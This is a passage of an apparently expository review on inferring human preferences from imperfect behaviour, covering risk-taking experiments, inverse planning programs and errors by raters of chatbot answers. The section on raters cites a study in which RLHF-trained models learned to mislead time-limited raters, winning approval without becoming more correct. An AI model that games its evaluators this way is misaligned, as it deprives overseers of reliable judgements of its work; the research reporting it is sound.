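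Both participants have the same averages, but a researcher could tell them apart by repeating the questions. The first would usually say $2.50 but would sometimes be far off, while the second would keep giving the same wrong answer. A learner could correct for the first person's errors by using her median answer. To correct for the second person's errors, it would need information about her default and how heavily she relies on it, as in the models where people fall back on what they expected.

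In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber measure this reliance by asking people how unsure they are that they have made the best choice. They use the answers to predict how far people's valuations are pulled towards a default. Someone who says she is very unsure should value a 10% chance and a 90% chance more alike than someone who feels certain. A pure noise account predicts that unsure people will give more varied answers, but not that their typical answer will move in a particular direction.

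According to Oprea's summary, Enke and Graeber measured this uncertainty and also deliberately made problems more complex. They linked the uncertainty to distorted valuations of gambles, errors in forecasts, and mistakes in revising probabilities after new evidence. Revising a probability can have a known right answer, so a taste for risk cannot explain those mistakes. This makes it more plausible that the same kind of pull affects gambles, where nobody knows the right answer.

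In Oprea's experiment, too, participants who thought they were more likely to have chosen badly had more distorted valuations, both of gambles and of riskless versions of them. So did those who answered quickly or gave different answers when the same problem came up again. In later work with Enke and Graeber, Oprea removed the delay from choices between earlier and later payments and found that much of people's apparent impatience was also insensitivity caused by complexity.

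If stated uncertainty reliably measured the pull, a preference learner could use it to correct for the pull without knowing the right answer. It could compare how people value gambles when they are more and less sure, and estimate what they would say if they had no doubts. But when Bernheim and colleagues had people choose between two options, those who rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 took the safer option 43% of the time, while the others took it 78% of the time. A learner that looked only at confident choices would conclude that people are even more averse to risk than their choices overall suggest.

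This is partly because low confidence often reflects the risk itself. Participants gave risk as the main reason for their doubt in half of the risky choices they were less than fully confident about. They gave a main reason that suggested a possible mistake, such as using a mental shortcut, in only 22% of them, compared with 52% for riskless choices. When participants were asked more precisely about the best decision, the figure for risky choices rose to 38%.

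Low confidence also went with weaker responses to changes in the amounts and percentages when there was no risk, as Enke and Graeber's account predicts, but with stronger responses when there was risk. The pull towards a default may therefore be easier to detect in valuations and forecasts than in choices between two gambles. Anyone using stated uncertainty to correct for errors would first need to check what people mean by it in that task.

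### Which tastes remain in dispute

The evidence for error is strongest for the link between cognitive ability and risk aversion, because the link reversed when experimenters rearranged the prizes. Apparent tastes also change under mental load, seemingly mostly because people choose less consistently. Neither result implies that risk aversion itself is an error, since a person can be averse to risk and still choose inconsistently.

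Error explains at least part of why people seem to exaggerate small chances. Oprea and Simonsohn agree that careless answers can produce this pattern and that experimenters have paid too little attention to the problem. They disagree about how much of the evidence for prospect theory comes from such answers. Simonsohn thinks Oprea's participants were too confused for us to learn much from them about earlier studies, some of which avoided the bias caused by a long list of sums by asking people to choose between a gamble and a single sum.

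Loss aversion is harder to attribute to error. In Oprea's student sample, it was only 54% as strong in the riskless copies as in the gambles, while the other distortions were 82% as strong. Oprea accepts that the difference could reflect a real dislike of losses, but points out that risk can also make a problem harder to think through. In a bidding experiment by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, people bid too much even when they knew the object's value to them, but they did so 20 percentage points less often than when its value was uncertain. Part of the difference between a gamble and its riskless copy may therefore come from the extra errors people make under risk.

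The evidence for a real taste is strongest for caution over small stakes. This caution persisted when instructions were made clearer, and it appeared in choices where random errors could not have produced it. Enke and Shubatt's estimates of 0.77 and 1.04 are also consistent with some real dislike of risk alongside the noise. But Oprea cites studies in which this caution faded as people gained experience, which would be surprising if it were a settled taste.

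One way to separate the two would be to give people the answer. If participants learned that a riskless copy paid $22.50, they would have no reason to value it at anything else. However, telling people the average payout of a real gamble has changed their valuations little. They may have understood the gamble and disliked the risk. Another explanation, from Oprea, is that they still had to work out how much the risk mattered to them, and knowing the average payout does not help with that.

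## Programs that infer goals from people who plan imperfectly

A program that watches someone cross a town can't change the task to see whether a mistake goes away, as experimenters can when they take the risk out of a gamble or rearrange a list of prizes. It has to work out from her route both where she wants to go and how she plans. But a route offers evidence that a single choice doesn't. If she walks past a shop, stops and turns back, she has probably changed her plan, and the place where she turned may show what she had overlooked.

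### A walker who gives in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early program that infers preferences and flaws together. In one of their examples, a walker takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. If she wanted a doughnut all along, she should have gone to another branch of the shop closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The softmax rule has to treat part of her walk as a random mistake.

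Impatience explains Alice's whole walk. To an impatient person, a reward d steps away feels worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 5 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth 9. When she sets off, the nearest doughnut is 4 steps away and feels worth 1.0, while the café is 7 steps away and feels worth 1.1, so she heads for the café. Four steps later, the second doughnut shop is 1 step away and the café is 3 steps away. The doughnut now feels worth 2.5 and the café 2.25, so she goes in for the doughnut.

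With these distances, Alice would have gone straight to the nearest doughnut if the café had been worth less than 8, and walked on if it had been worth more than 10. Anyone who knows k can therefore learn a good deal about her preferences from her lapse. The program isn't given k, so it considers many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and random noise. It calculates how probable each combination makes her route and gives more weight to those that make it more probable.

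Several combinations of goals, beliefs and weaknesses usually fit the same walk. A second walker, Beth, takes a long way round to the café. She may have foreseen that she would give in if she passed the doughnut shop. But her route also passes a noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the noodle shop closed. The program keeps both explanations until another walk makes one more likely.

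In one example, a walker eats doughnuts on two occasions and goes to the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, the option she chose less often. That isn't much better than a coin flip, but the probability rises if the program is set up to treat very noisy behaviour as unlikely. A version that doesn't model impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, 54% said that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

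Those 50 people didn't know the walker's true preferences either, so their agreement with the program shows only that it reasons somewhat as people do. Participants who had watched Alice choose the café on earlier days rated temptation as the best explanation of her lapse, while those who had seen only one walk more often suggested that she didn't know about the closer branch or liked the second one better.

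This model covers errors caused by false beliefs and impatience, not by difficulty. Alice can see both shops, and the route is easy to plan. But if the way to the café ran through a maze of alleys, and she kept getting lost and ending up at the doughnut shop, a learner that counted her visits would again conclude that she preferred doughnuts. To avoid this mistake, the learner would need a model of how people get lost.

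### Searching a little, acting, and searching again

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) provide such a model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. One of their test worlds is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys, and three gems, one of which the player wants.

The simulated player doesn't plan the whole route. She first draws a budget at random, which is the number of positions she will consider before she stops thinking. With the settings they mostly used, it averages about 38. She then searches outwards from where she stands. For each position s that she might explore next, she adds the steps needed to reach it to a rough guess of the steps remaining to the gem, and calls the total f(s). She explores positions with probability

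$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{f(s)}{\gamma}\right)$$

The same softmax rule now determines which positions she explores in her mental search. At γ = 1, she is 2.7 times as likely to explore a position with an estimated total of 7 steps as one with a total of 8. When the budget runs out, she walks to the last position she selected, usually a promising one, and searches again from there. She also searches again if something unexpected happens on the way. She follows each plan without error while it lasts.

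The observing program runs this model for every gem. It keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, with ten guesses for each possible goal in the main tests. When the player moves, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others. If a guess's plan runs out, the program extends it with another short search, so it never has to find the best complete route to every gem.

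In one example, the player wants the blue gem, which she can reach only by first collecting two keys at the bottom of the maze. She spends the key she already has on the first door in her way and can then never reach the gem. The program rules out the red gem when she walks past the door to it, and infers that she wants the blue one when she opens the wrong door. A softmax model that assumes perfect play afterwards would count the same move as evidence that she doesn't want the blue gem, because the move makes that gem impossible to get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to recognise such failures and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired".

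In another example, the player picks up one key, heads off, and then turns back for a second key that she needs for the blue gem. When she turns back, the planning program switches its guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. The softmax program keeps giving yellow a high probability, because its rule treats undoing a step as a fairly ordinary mistake. Eight people watched ten such paths and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning program's and 0.51 with the softmax program's.

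The planning program's advantage in accuracy is less clear. The table shows how often each program ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of a path. Besides the maze, the tasks involved a taxi collecting a passenger, someone stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and an intruder attacking a set of computer servers.

| Task | Possible goals | Planning model | Softmax | Softmax, given the paths in advance |
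|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The softmax program has to work out how good every action is in every situation for every goal. All the tasks but the taxi had too many situations for it to finish, and in two of them it did no better than guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave another version the paths in advance so that it could focus on the situations that mattered. This isn't possible in practice, but it separates the effect of the choice model from the effect of limited computation. At this stage of the paths, that version beat the planning model on all four tasks, though the planning model had been ahead on three of them after a quarter of the path.

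The main benefit in these tests was speed. The test paths came from a perfect planner or the planning model itself, not from people. The planning program also inferred the right goal for 79% of paths by five human players in the maze and 73% in the block task, but those tests did not compare it with a softmax program.

The program can choose only from a short list of goals that someone has written down. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes this restriction for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. It describes a goal as a small computer program, which can include the order of the steps and constraints on where things go. It also allows for imperfect planning in both the choice of steps and the path of each movement.

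### Inferring how far someone searched

The program in the gem maze assumes a typical search budget, but *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers the budget from behaviour. In its opening example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the path to the orange star is harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue star, even though the orange one is no farther away than before. No softmax model can explain the switch, because neither the stars nor the length of the best path has changed. A learner that recognises the limited search could hint at which way to turn at the start, while a softmax learner might bring the agent the blue star.

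The method treats the budget b as unknown and averages over its possible values:

$$P(a) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(a \mid \text{reward}, b)$$

The learner has to simulate the person at every budget, which could be slow, so the method uses searches that can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so one run covers them all. The learner then adjusts the rewards and the probabilities of the budgets together to fit the observed actions as well as possible.

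Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model with a hidden budget predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for the softmax model. A random choice among four directions would be right about 25% of the time, so softmax was a weak baseline. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from the values it inferred for the exits. The learner was therefore still partly wrong about what the agents wanted, even with the right kind of planner and nearly the right budgets.

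With people, the gains in prediction nearly disappeared. In 46,994 rounds of a game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is even more purple. The budget here is the number of times the speaker reasons about how the listener will interpret a word. When the learner estimated a separate budget for each level of skill, it identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for softmax. With a separate budget for each level of difficulty, it scored 82.7%, compared with 83.5% for softmax. A model in which the speaker doesn't reason about the listener scored 83.3%.

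The inferred budgets still made sense. Speakers seemed to think about the listener only when the colours were hardest to tell apart, and the least successful players seemed never to do so. Like the volunteers who spent longer on hard routes and bulb problems, these speakers appear to have put more effort into harder tasks. A softmax model would have to represent this change as a difference in precision, and the precisions it inferred showed no such clear pattern.

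Chess gave a similar result. The hidden-budget model predicted 44.2% of moves when its budget could vary with the player's rating. A competing search model, which instead varied how closely the search followed its initial move estimates, predicted 43.8%. Inferred budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Unlike the depth-limited engines that matched weak players poorly, this search evaluated positions using a method learned from human games, which may be why it fits human play better. But the model assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess experiment did not test whether it could infer goals.

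### Competence that depends on the situation

Simulating a search requires a model of how the person searches. A simpler approach is to estimate how competent each person is in each kind of situation and leave the cause open. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with two lists of numbers, one for the skills that a situation s requires and one for the skills that person i has. The program multiplies the lists together item by item, adds up the results and converts the total into an expertise ρ between 0 and 1. The person then chooses action a with probability

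$$P_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,P^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{\text{number of actions}}$$

where P* is what an expert would do. If there are five actions and an expert would always take the first, someone with an expertise of 0.5 takes it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

The program learns the expert's behaviour and everyone's expertise at the same time. In one simulation, the player had to unlock a door, pass through a gap in a strip of lava and then reach a green square. Each of three demonstrators was an expert at one of these tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average. The program learned whom to copy at each stage and scored 0.70. When the demonstrators acted expertly half the time outside their speciality, the program scored slightly lower than the best demonstrator.

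Of the four experiments, this was the only one in which letting expertise vary with the situation helped. The other three included people steering a robot arm and Lichess players in endgames with only kings and pawns. In the chess test, estimated expertise rose steadily with rating, from 0.921 for the lowest fifth of players to 0.933 for the highest, so the method can rank people by skill without using their ratings. But blunder rates in chess differ enormously between positions, so if letting expertise vary by position didn't help, the model evidently missed much of what makes a position hard.

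The demonstrator who takes the first action 60% of the time also illustrates a limit that Beliaev and colleagues analyse. People would make the same choices whether an expert would always take that action and everyone who has faced the situation is half competent, or everyone is fully competent and an expert would take it only 60% of the time. The program can rule out one explanation only if the situation calls for skills that people have also used elsewhere, and if it has correctly identified those skills. It would mistake an error that nearly everyone makes for expertise, because the formula never makes an expert's favourite action less likely than the others.

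This method learns what to do and not what people want. Lerner applies a similar idea to rewards, using a precision β(s) that varies with the situation. A path becomes less likely as its total cost grows, and each moment's cost counts in proportion to the precision at that moment:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\!\left(-\sum_s \beta(s)\,c(s)\right)$$

Both the cost c(s) and the precision β(s) are weighted sums of the same features, such as the distance to an obstacle or the number of people nearby. Suppose the cost weights for two features are 3 and 1 and the precision weights are 1 and 2. Swapping the two pairs doesn't change any product of β and c, so it doesn't change any prediction. A learner that observes only one person therefore can't determine which pair describes her wishes and which describes her competence. This is worse than the usual confound between precision and value gap, because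 that confound leaves only the scale of the reward unknown. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also describes the usual confound for competitive games.

Observing a second person who shares the goal but errs in different places can identify the cost, which must be the pair of weights that both people have in common. Lerner planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked, but reports no full experiments. A good test would be whether a program earns more points in the game by acting on the reward this model infers than by acting on the reward from a constant-noise model.

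In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) model people as sharing a reward r, but person i acts on a distorted version of it, r + ε_i, with their own precision β_i. The distortion can make someone regularly choose a worse option, which no change in precision can do. In one simulated grid, errors often led the demonstrators into the top left corner, and standard inverse reinforcement learning assigned a high value to that corner. The new method largely removed this bias. Over 121 combinations of precision and distortion, acting on its rewards earned 30.3% more on average.

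In those simulations, each demonstrator's distortion was random and averaged zero across people, so one person's errors did not help predict another's. If a confusing sign had sent everybody to the same corner, the method would presumably have inferred that the common reward favoured that corner. The basic model also allows the opposite mistake, in which the common reward is zero and everyone simply has their own tastes. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large distortions. They do not guarantee that their reward is closer to the truth than the standard one, and they checked the inferred rewards only in the grid.

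All these methods assume that each person's way of choosing stays the same while the program observes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on modelling human feedback generally does the same. A program that assumes this might infer that someone who gets better at a game over an afternoon wants the prize more by the end.

### Better predictions with much the same reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested limited planning on people in more lifelike tasks. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road with traffic. In the other, 47 people drove a car along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake other cars. Both games ran in real time, so a player who stopped to think could run out of time or collide with a car.

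The method trains several simulated players with the same reward. Each player explicitly adds up the reward over a different number of steps, then uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. The number of steps ranges from 2 to 10 in the crossing game and from 12 to 24 on the highway, where 24 steps take about five seconds. Another program classifies moves as simulated or human, and the method uses its output to adjust the reward. Finally, the method estimates how much weight to give each planning depth in each situation. For instance, when a car is close, the shorter depths gain weight in the crossing game and the longer ones on the highway.

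The table shows the share of moves that each method predicted in maps and traffic scenarios it had not seen before.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on planning | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth for everyone | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth varies between attempts | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying moves without inferring a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

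Limiting depth and letting the limit vary with the situation raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.647 in the crossing game and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the highway. A single limited depth produced about three-fifths of the improvement in the crossing game but less than a third on the highway. The rest came from letting the depth vary.

Replacing the planning model hardly changed the inferred rewards. Across situations and actions, the new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. When Kim and colleagues trained the same method twice from different starting points, the two rewards correlated at 0.80 to 0.88. Replacing the model therefore changed the reward only slightly more than retraining did in the crossing game, and no more than retraining did on the highway.

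The standard method may have already found roughly what people wanted and been wrong only about how they pursued it. Both methods could also share an error. A correlation between two inferred rewards can't show which explanation is right, and even a correlation of 0.75 allows large disagreements in particular situations. The study does show that a learner can predict people's actions much better without much change in the goals it infers. The best predictor in the table infers no goals at all. Shah and colleagues found something similar in their simulations, where the method that best predicted the agents' moves inferred almost useless rewards. Choosing a model of human error by how well it predicts may therefore lead to one that is no better at identifying preferences.

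Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to the part of the road and how close the cars were. Both methods inferred that stepping forward was worth more than standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often in six of them. A learner that assumed people most value the action they take most often would have concluded that participants preferred standing still in those six.

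The inferred planning depth is less certain as a measure of the people themselves. In the highway game, estimates of how much a participant's planning depth changed near another car did not agree well between training runs. More impulsive participants had larger changes in depth near cars in both games, but in the crossing game this link could easily have been due to chance.

A poor fit can reveal that something is wrong with a model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver who pays different amounts of attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. A standard learner could not reproduce the driver's behaviour, even by adjusting the driver's rewards, precision, rate of random choices and patience together. An error in one kind of situation may produce behaviour that no set of preferences would. In other cases, though, a false reward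 will fit the behaviour well, so the fit won't reveal the mistake.

### What a wrong model of error costs

Researchers can check whether an inferred reward is right only if they know the true one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose rewards they had set themselves. They argue that real people's rewards would be hard to establish, because an experimenter who asked what someone wanted would have to trust the answer. Each simulated person departed from perfect planning in one of eight ways. For example, some looked only a few steps ahead, while others expected good luck, overestimated their control over events, or followed the softmax rule.

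The learner observed up to 30 steps in one of 20 small random worlds, then assigned a probability to each of 64 possible rewards. If it assumed the softmax rule when the person had a different flaw, it could give the true reward a lower probability than it had before observing any steps.

In a small grid, for example, a person can reach a reward of 1 nearby or a reward of 4 farther away. She looks only four steps ahead, so she never considers the larger reward and walks to the smaller one. A softmax learner assumes that she considered both, and infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Seeing her repeat the trip increases the learner's confidence in this mistaken inference.

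An approximate model of the flaw avoided much of this damage. A learner that assumed the right type of flaw but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed softmax. Sometimes a learner with a slightly wrong type also beat the softmax learner, as when it mistook a person who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps for one who cares less and less about the future, or the reverse. This suggests that, for errors that depend on difficulty, a rough model of limited search may be worth having even if nobody knows exactly how people search. Chan and colleagues did not test that directly, since their short-sighted people looked the same number of steps ahead in easy and hard situations.

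More surprisingly, mistakes could help a learner that modeled them. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward she had, so the learner could infer almost nothing about her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching her gave the learner about as much information as ruling out half the rewards. The player who wasted her key on the wrong door revealed her goal in the same way. Chan and colleagues warn that this benefit, unlike the protection from large errors, requires a precise model of the flaw.

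Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show theoretically that a very small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They construct these cases to be as harmful as possible. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on how wrong the reward can be.

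*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a learner that has to use a single precision, and is unsure of it, should choose one that is slightly too low rather than slightly too high. In its simulations, a low value gave a better estimate than a high one of how likely the person was to take the best action, though the size of the effect also depended on how much behaviour the learner saw. A program that overestimates a person's precision has to treat her mistakes as intentional.

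## People who rate AI answers

The programs in the maze and driving studies inferred goals from long sequences of actions. Chatbot developers usually collect simpler data by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

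The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to relate the scores of two answers, A and B, to the votes on them. It is the softmax rule for two options, with β set to 1 and the difference in scores as the value gap. As Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, training adjusts the scores to make the observed votes as probable as possible under this formula. Each vote for A shifts the gap in A's favour, and an unexpected vote shifts it more than an expected one. If a share q of raters choose A, the effects of votes for A and votes for B cancel when the gap reaches log(q/(1 − q)).

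Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly, but the most common method still uses the same formula. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, name two ways the formula fails in practice. People can have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and different raters want different things. A third problem is that raters' errors depend on how difficult the task is.

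### A flaw that raters can't see

Suppose a chatbot offers two proofs of the same theorem. The first is valid, but the second divides by a quantity that can be zero, in a line that looks routine. The raters want valid proofs, and if they noticed the flaw, they would value the first proof 5 units more than the second. Given that difference, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 99.3% of them will choose the first proof.

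But hardly any raters notice the flaw, and the valid proof gets 52 votes out of 100. The reward model therefore gives the two proofs almost the same score, with the valid one 0.08 higher. If the flawed proof also has a better layout and gets 70 of the 100 votes, the model scores it 0.85 higher than the valid one.

Raters' errors also affect answers that nobody has rated, because the reward model scores those too. Suppose raters catch simple arithmetic slips and reject those proofs 95% of the time. The reward model can then learn to subtract 2.94 points for a slip and 0.08 for a hidden division by zero, and to add 0.93 for a good layout. Training a chatbot on these scores will remove the slips and improve the layout, but it will do almost nothing about the hidden flaws. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something similar in older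 models. After training, the models' answers won more approval from time-limited raters, but hardly more of the answers were correct.

### How often raters are right

Few studies have measured how accurately people judge AI answers at different levels of difficulty. In most of the recent ones, people judge whether a single answer is right, not which of two is better.

In the largest study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The researchers let them search online and compared their verdicts with reference labels from high-quality raters. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

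An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers took the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The human majority was right 71.3% of the time on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and the figures imply about 82% on the rest. A learner that assumed constant noise would infer that people cared only about 60% as much about getting the low-confidence sentences right as the others. But the AI's confidence is a rough guide to what people find hard, and the reference labels may also be less reliable for the low-confidence sentences.

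The majority verdicts also suggest that people tended to get the same sentences wrong. Each sentence had about five ratings. If each rating independently had a 75% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual figure was almost ten points lower. The way the study settled ties may explain part of the gap, but differences in skill between raters would not, as long as each sentence got a random mix of raters.

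Accuracy fell more steeply in *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), where people looked for facts in banks' public disclosures. Without AI help, their answers matched the reference answers 66.7% of the time on simple questions, 61.3% on moderately complex ones and 34.5% on the most complex. An interactive AI tool raised these figures to 90.0%, 73.0% and 40.7%, so it helped least on the most complex questions. However, there were only 153 unaided answers. People also did much worse at picking a category than at answering yes or no, so the complex questions may have been harder partly because they had more possible answers.

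Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge AI answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and students were paid more for judging more accurately. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. The working did not noticeably help, and with about 150 judgements per condition, the difference could easily be chance. All the problems came from two adjacent difficulty levels, so the study can't show how accuracy changes as problems get harder.

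In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues used AI raters instead of students and looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted when they saw only the final answer. When shown the working, the raters caught 72% of these errors in answers the model wrote before preference training, and 60% in answers it wrote afterwards.

None of these studies asked people to compare two AI answers whose difference in quality was known and fixed, so nobody yet knows how much misattribution real preference data contain. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that raters who can't follow code, or who have many facts to check, may judge by writing style instead. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as motivation rather than as a finding.

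### Labels that look like noise

Machine-learning researchers call wrong votes "label noise", and call the noise "instance-dependent" if its rate varies from item to item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise rates for five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with the predictions of a classifier trained on the same kind of data, and took the share of flagged labels as the noise rate. The rate was 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, and just under 4% for HelpSteer, in which people scored answers for helpfulness and other qualities.

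A flagged label need not be a mistake. If 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones, a classifier will learn to predict the short answer, and Cleanlab may flag the votes of the people who preferred the long one. HH-RLHF probably contains many disagreements of this kind. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the dataset's makers, who let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not select them for agreement. Raters also split when two answers are close in quality. If every pair in the dataset had a score gap of 0.45, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that 39% of votes went to the worse answer.

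The format of the data may also matter. Pan and colleagues' method scores one answer at a time, which suits HelpSteer. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers a rater preferred, and if the losing answer gets the label "bad", the weaker of two excellent answers will look like a labelling error. Part of the difference between 39% and 4% could come from converting preferences into labels this way.

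The flawed proof shows the opposite problem. If the classifier was trained on votes that favour the good layout, it will predict that people prefer the flawed proof. Cleanlab may then flag the few raters who noticed the division by zero and pass the majority who missed it.

Pan and colleagues use the estimated noise rate to decide how much data to ignore. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch. It matches labelled answers with the reward model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the predicted score. If the estimated noise rate is 20%, the method keeps only the 80% that match best and leaves out the rest. In tests where the researchers flipped a fifth of HelpSteer's labels, this reduced the reward model's squared error from 0.083 to 0.063.

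The method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. But a valid proof and an invalid one may differ by only a single line, so the method could discard the votes that distinguish them. Pan and colleagues accept that it may fail when the noise is systematic. Their tests flipped labels at set rates, which does not reproduce the concentration of errors on hard items.

Discarding unreliable raters can also shift the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority view on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters who erred equally in both directions would rarely change so many majorities, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was indeed mostly in one direction. Some of those raters may have had no real opinion, and others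 may have had one but found the question hard.

Chittepu and colleagues also test their method against errors that they describe as reflecting annotation difficulty, but the only difficulty they simulate is a small value gap. Their raters see two comparisons, each with a preferred answer, and say which preference is stronger. The simulated rater follows the softmax rule, where the value gap is the difference in strength between the two preferences and β = 1/τ, with τ setting the amount of noise. At τ = 1, the rater errs 38% of the time when the value gap is 0.5, but less than 1% of the time when it is 5. Raising τ adds errors at every gap, but two questions with the same gap still have the same error rate. Their method held up well as τ rose from 1 to 16, which is good evidence that it can cope with close calls but doesn't show whether it can cope with large differences that raters can't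 see.

### Asking questions that people can answer

If some comparisons are too hard, a developer could choose easier ones. Bıyık and colleagues (2019) proposed this for robots in *Asking Easy Questions*. Earlier methods looked for the question whose answer the program was least able to predict, which can lead to a choice between two nearly identical options. Bıyık and colleagues instead maximised the information that the program could expect from the answer:

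$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the program is about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the rewards r that the program considers possible. A good question is one whose answer the program can't predict but the person can easily give.

Suppose the program is considering two possible rewards that favour opposite answers. If the question is easy and the person would follow her reward 95% of the time, her answer provides 0.71 bits of information. If the question is hard and she would follow it only 60% of the time, her answer provides 0.03 bits, so the easy question provides about 25 times as much information.

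But the program uses a softmax model of the person to work out how easy a question is, so "easy" means that the gap is large. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that a rater cares about validity or layout. The pair of proofs looks like an excellent question, because the model predicts that a rater who cares about validity will choose the valid proof 99.3% of the time, and that one who cares about layout will choose the flawed proof equally often. The rater misses the flaw and picks the flawed proof. The program now assigns a probability of 99.3% to her caring about layout. If its model had accounted for raters who care about validity still picking the flawed proof 70% of the time, that probability would have been only 59%. Choosing questions this way can therefore lead a program to choose the comparisons that mislead it most.

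To avoid this, a developer needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the estimated gap, such as how often raters are right about similar answers that someone has checked. A developer can also break a hard question into easier ones. Jain and colleagues asked raters about single sentences rather than whole answers because reliable reference labels were easier to get for sentences. They also tested ways to help raters with sentences the AI fact-checker was unsure about. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence worked best. When raters with this help judged the doubtful sentences and the AI judged the rest, 91.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Showing raters the AI's own verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice.

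Chittepu and colleagues ask raters which of two preferences is stronger. This is also meant to be easier than giving a number, and it may be, but a rater who can't see the flaw in one of two proofs will still say that her preference between them is weak.

Collecting votes only on easy questions has a drawback. If the votes cover only proofs with obvious mistakes, the reward model has to generalize from them to proofs with hidden mistakes. It might learn to penalize all invalid proofs, or only those with obvious mistakes.

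### How long raters take

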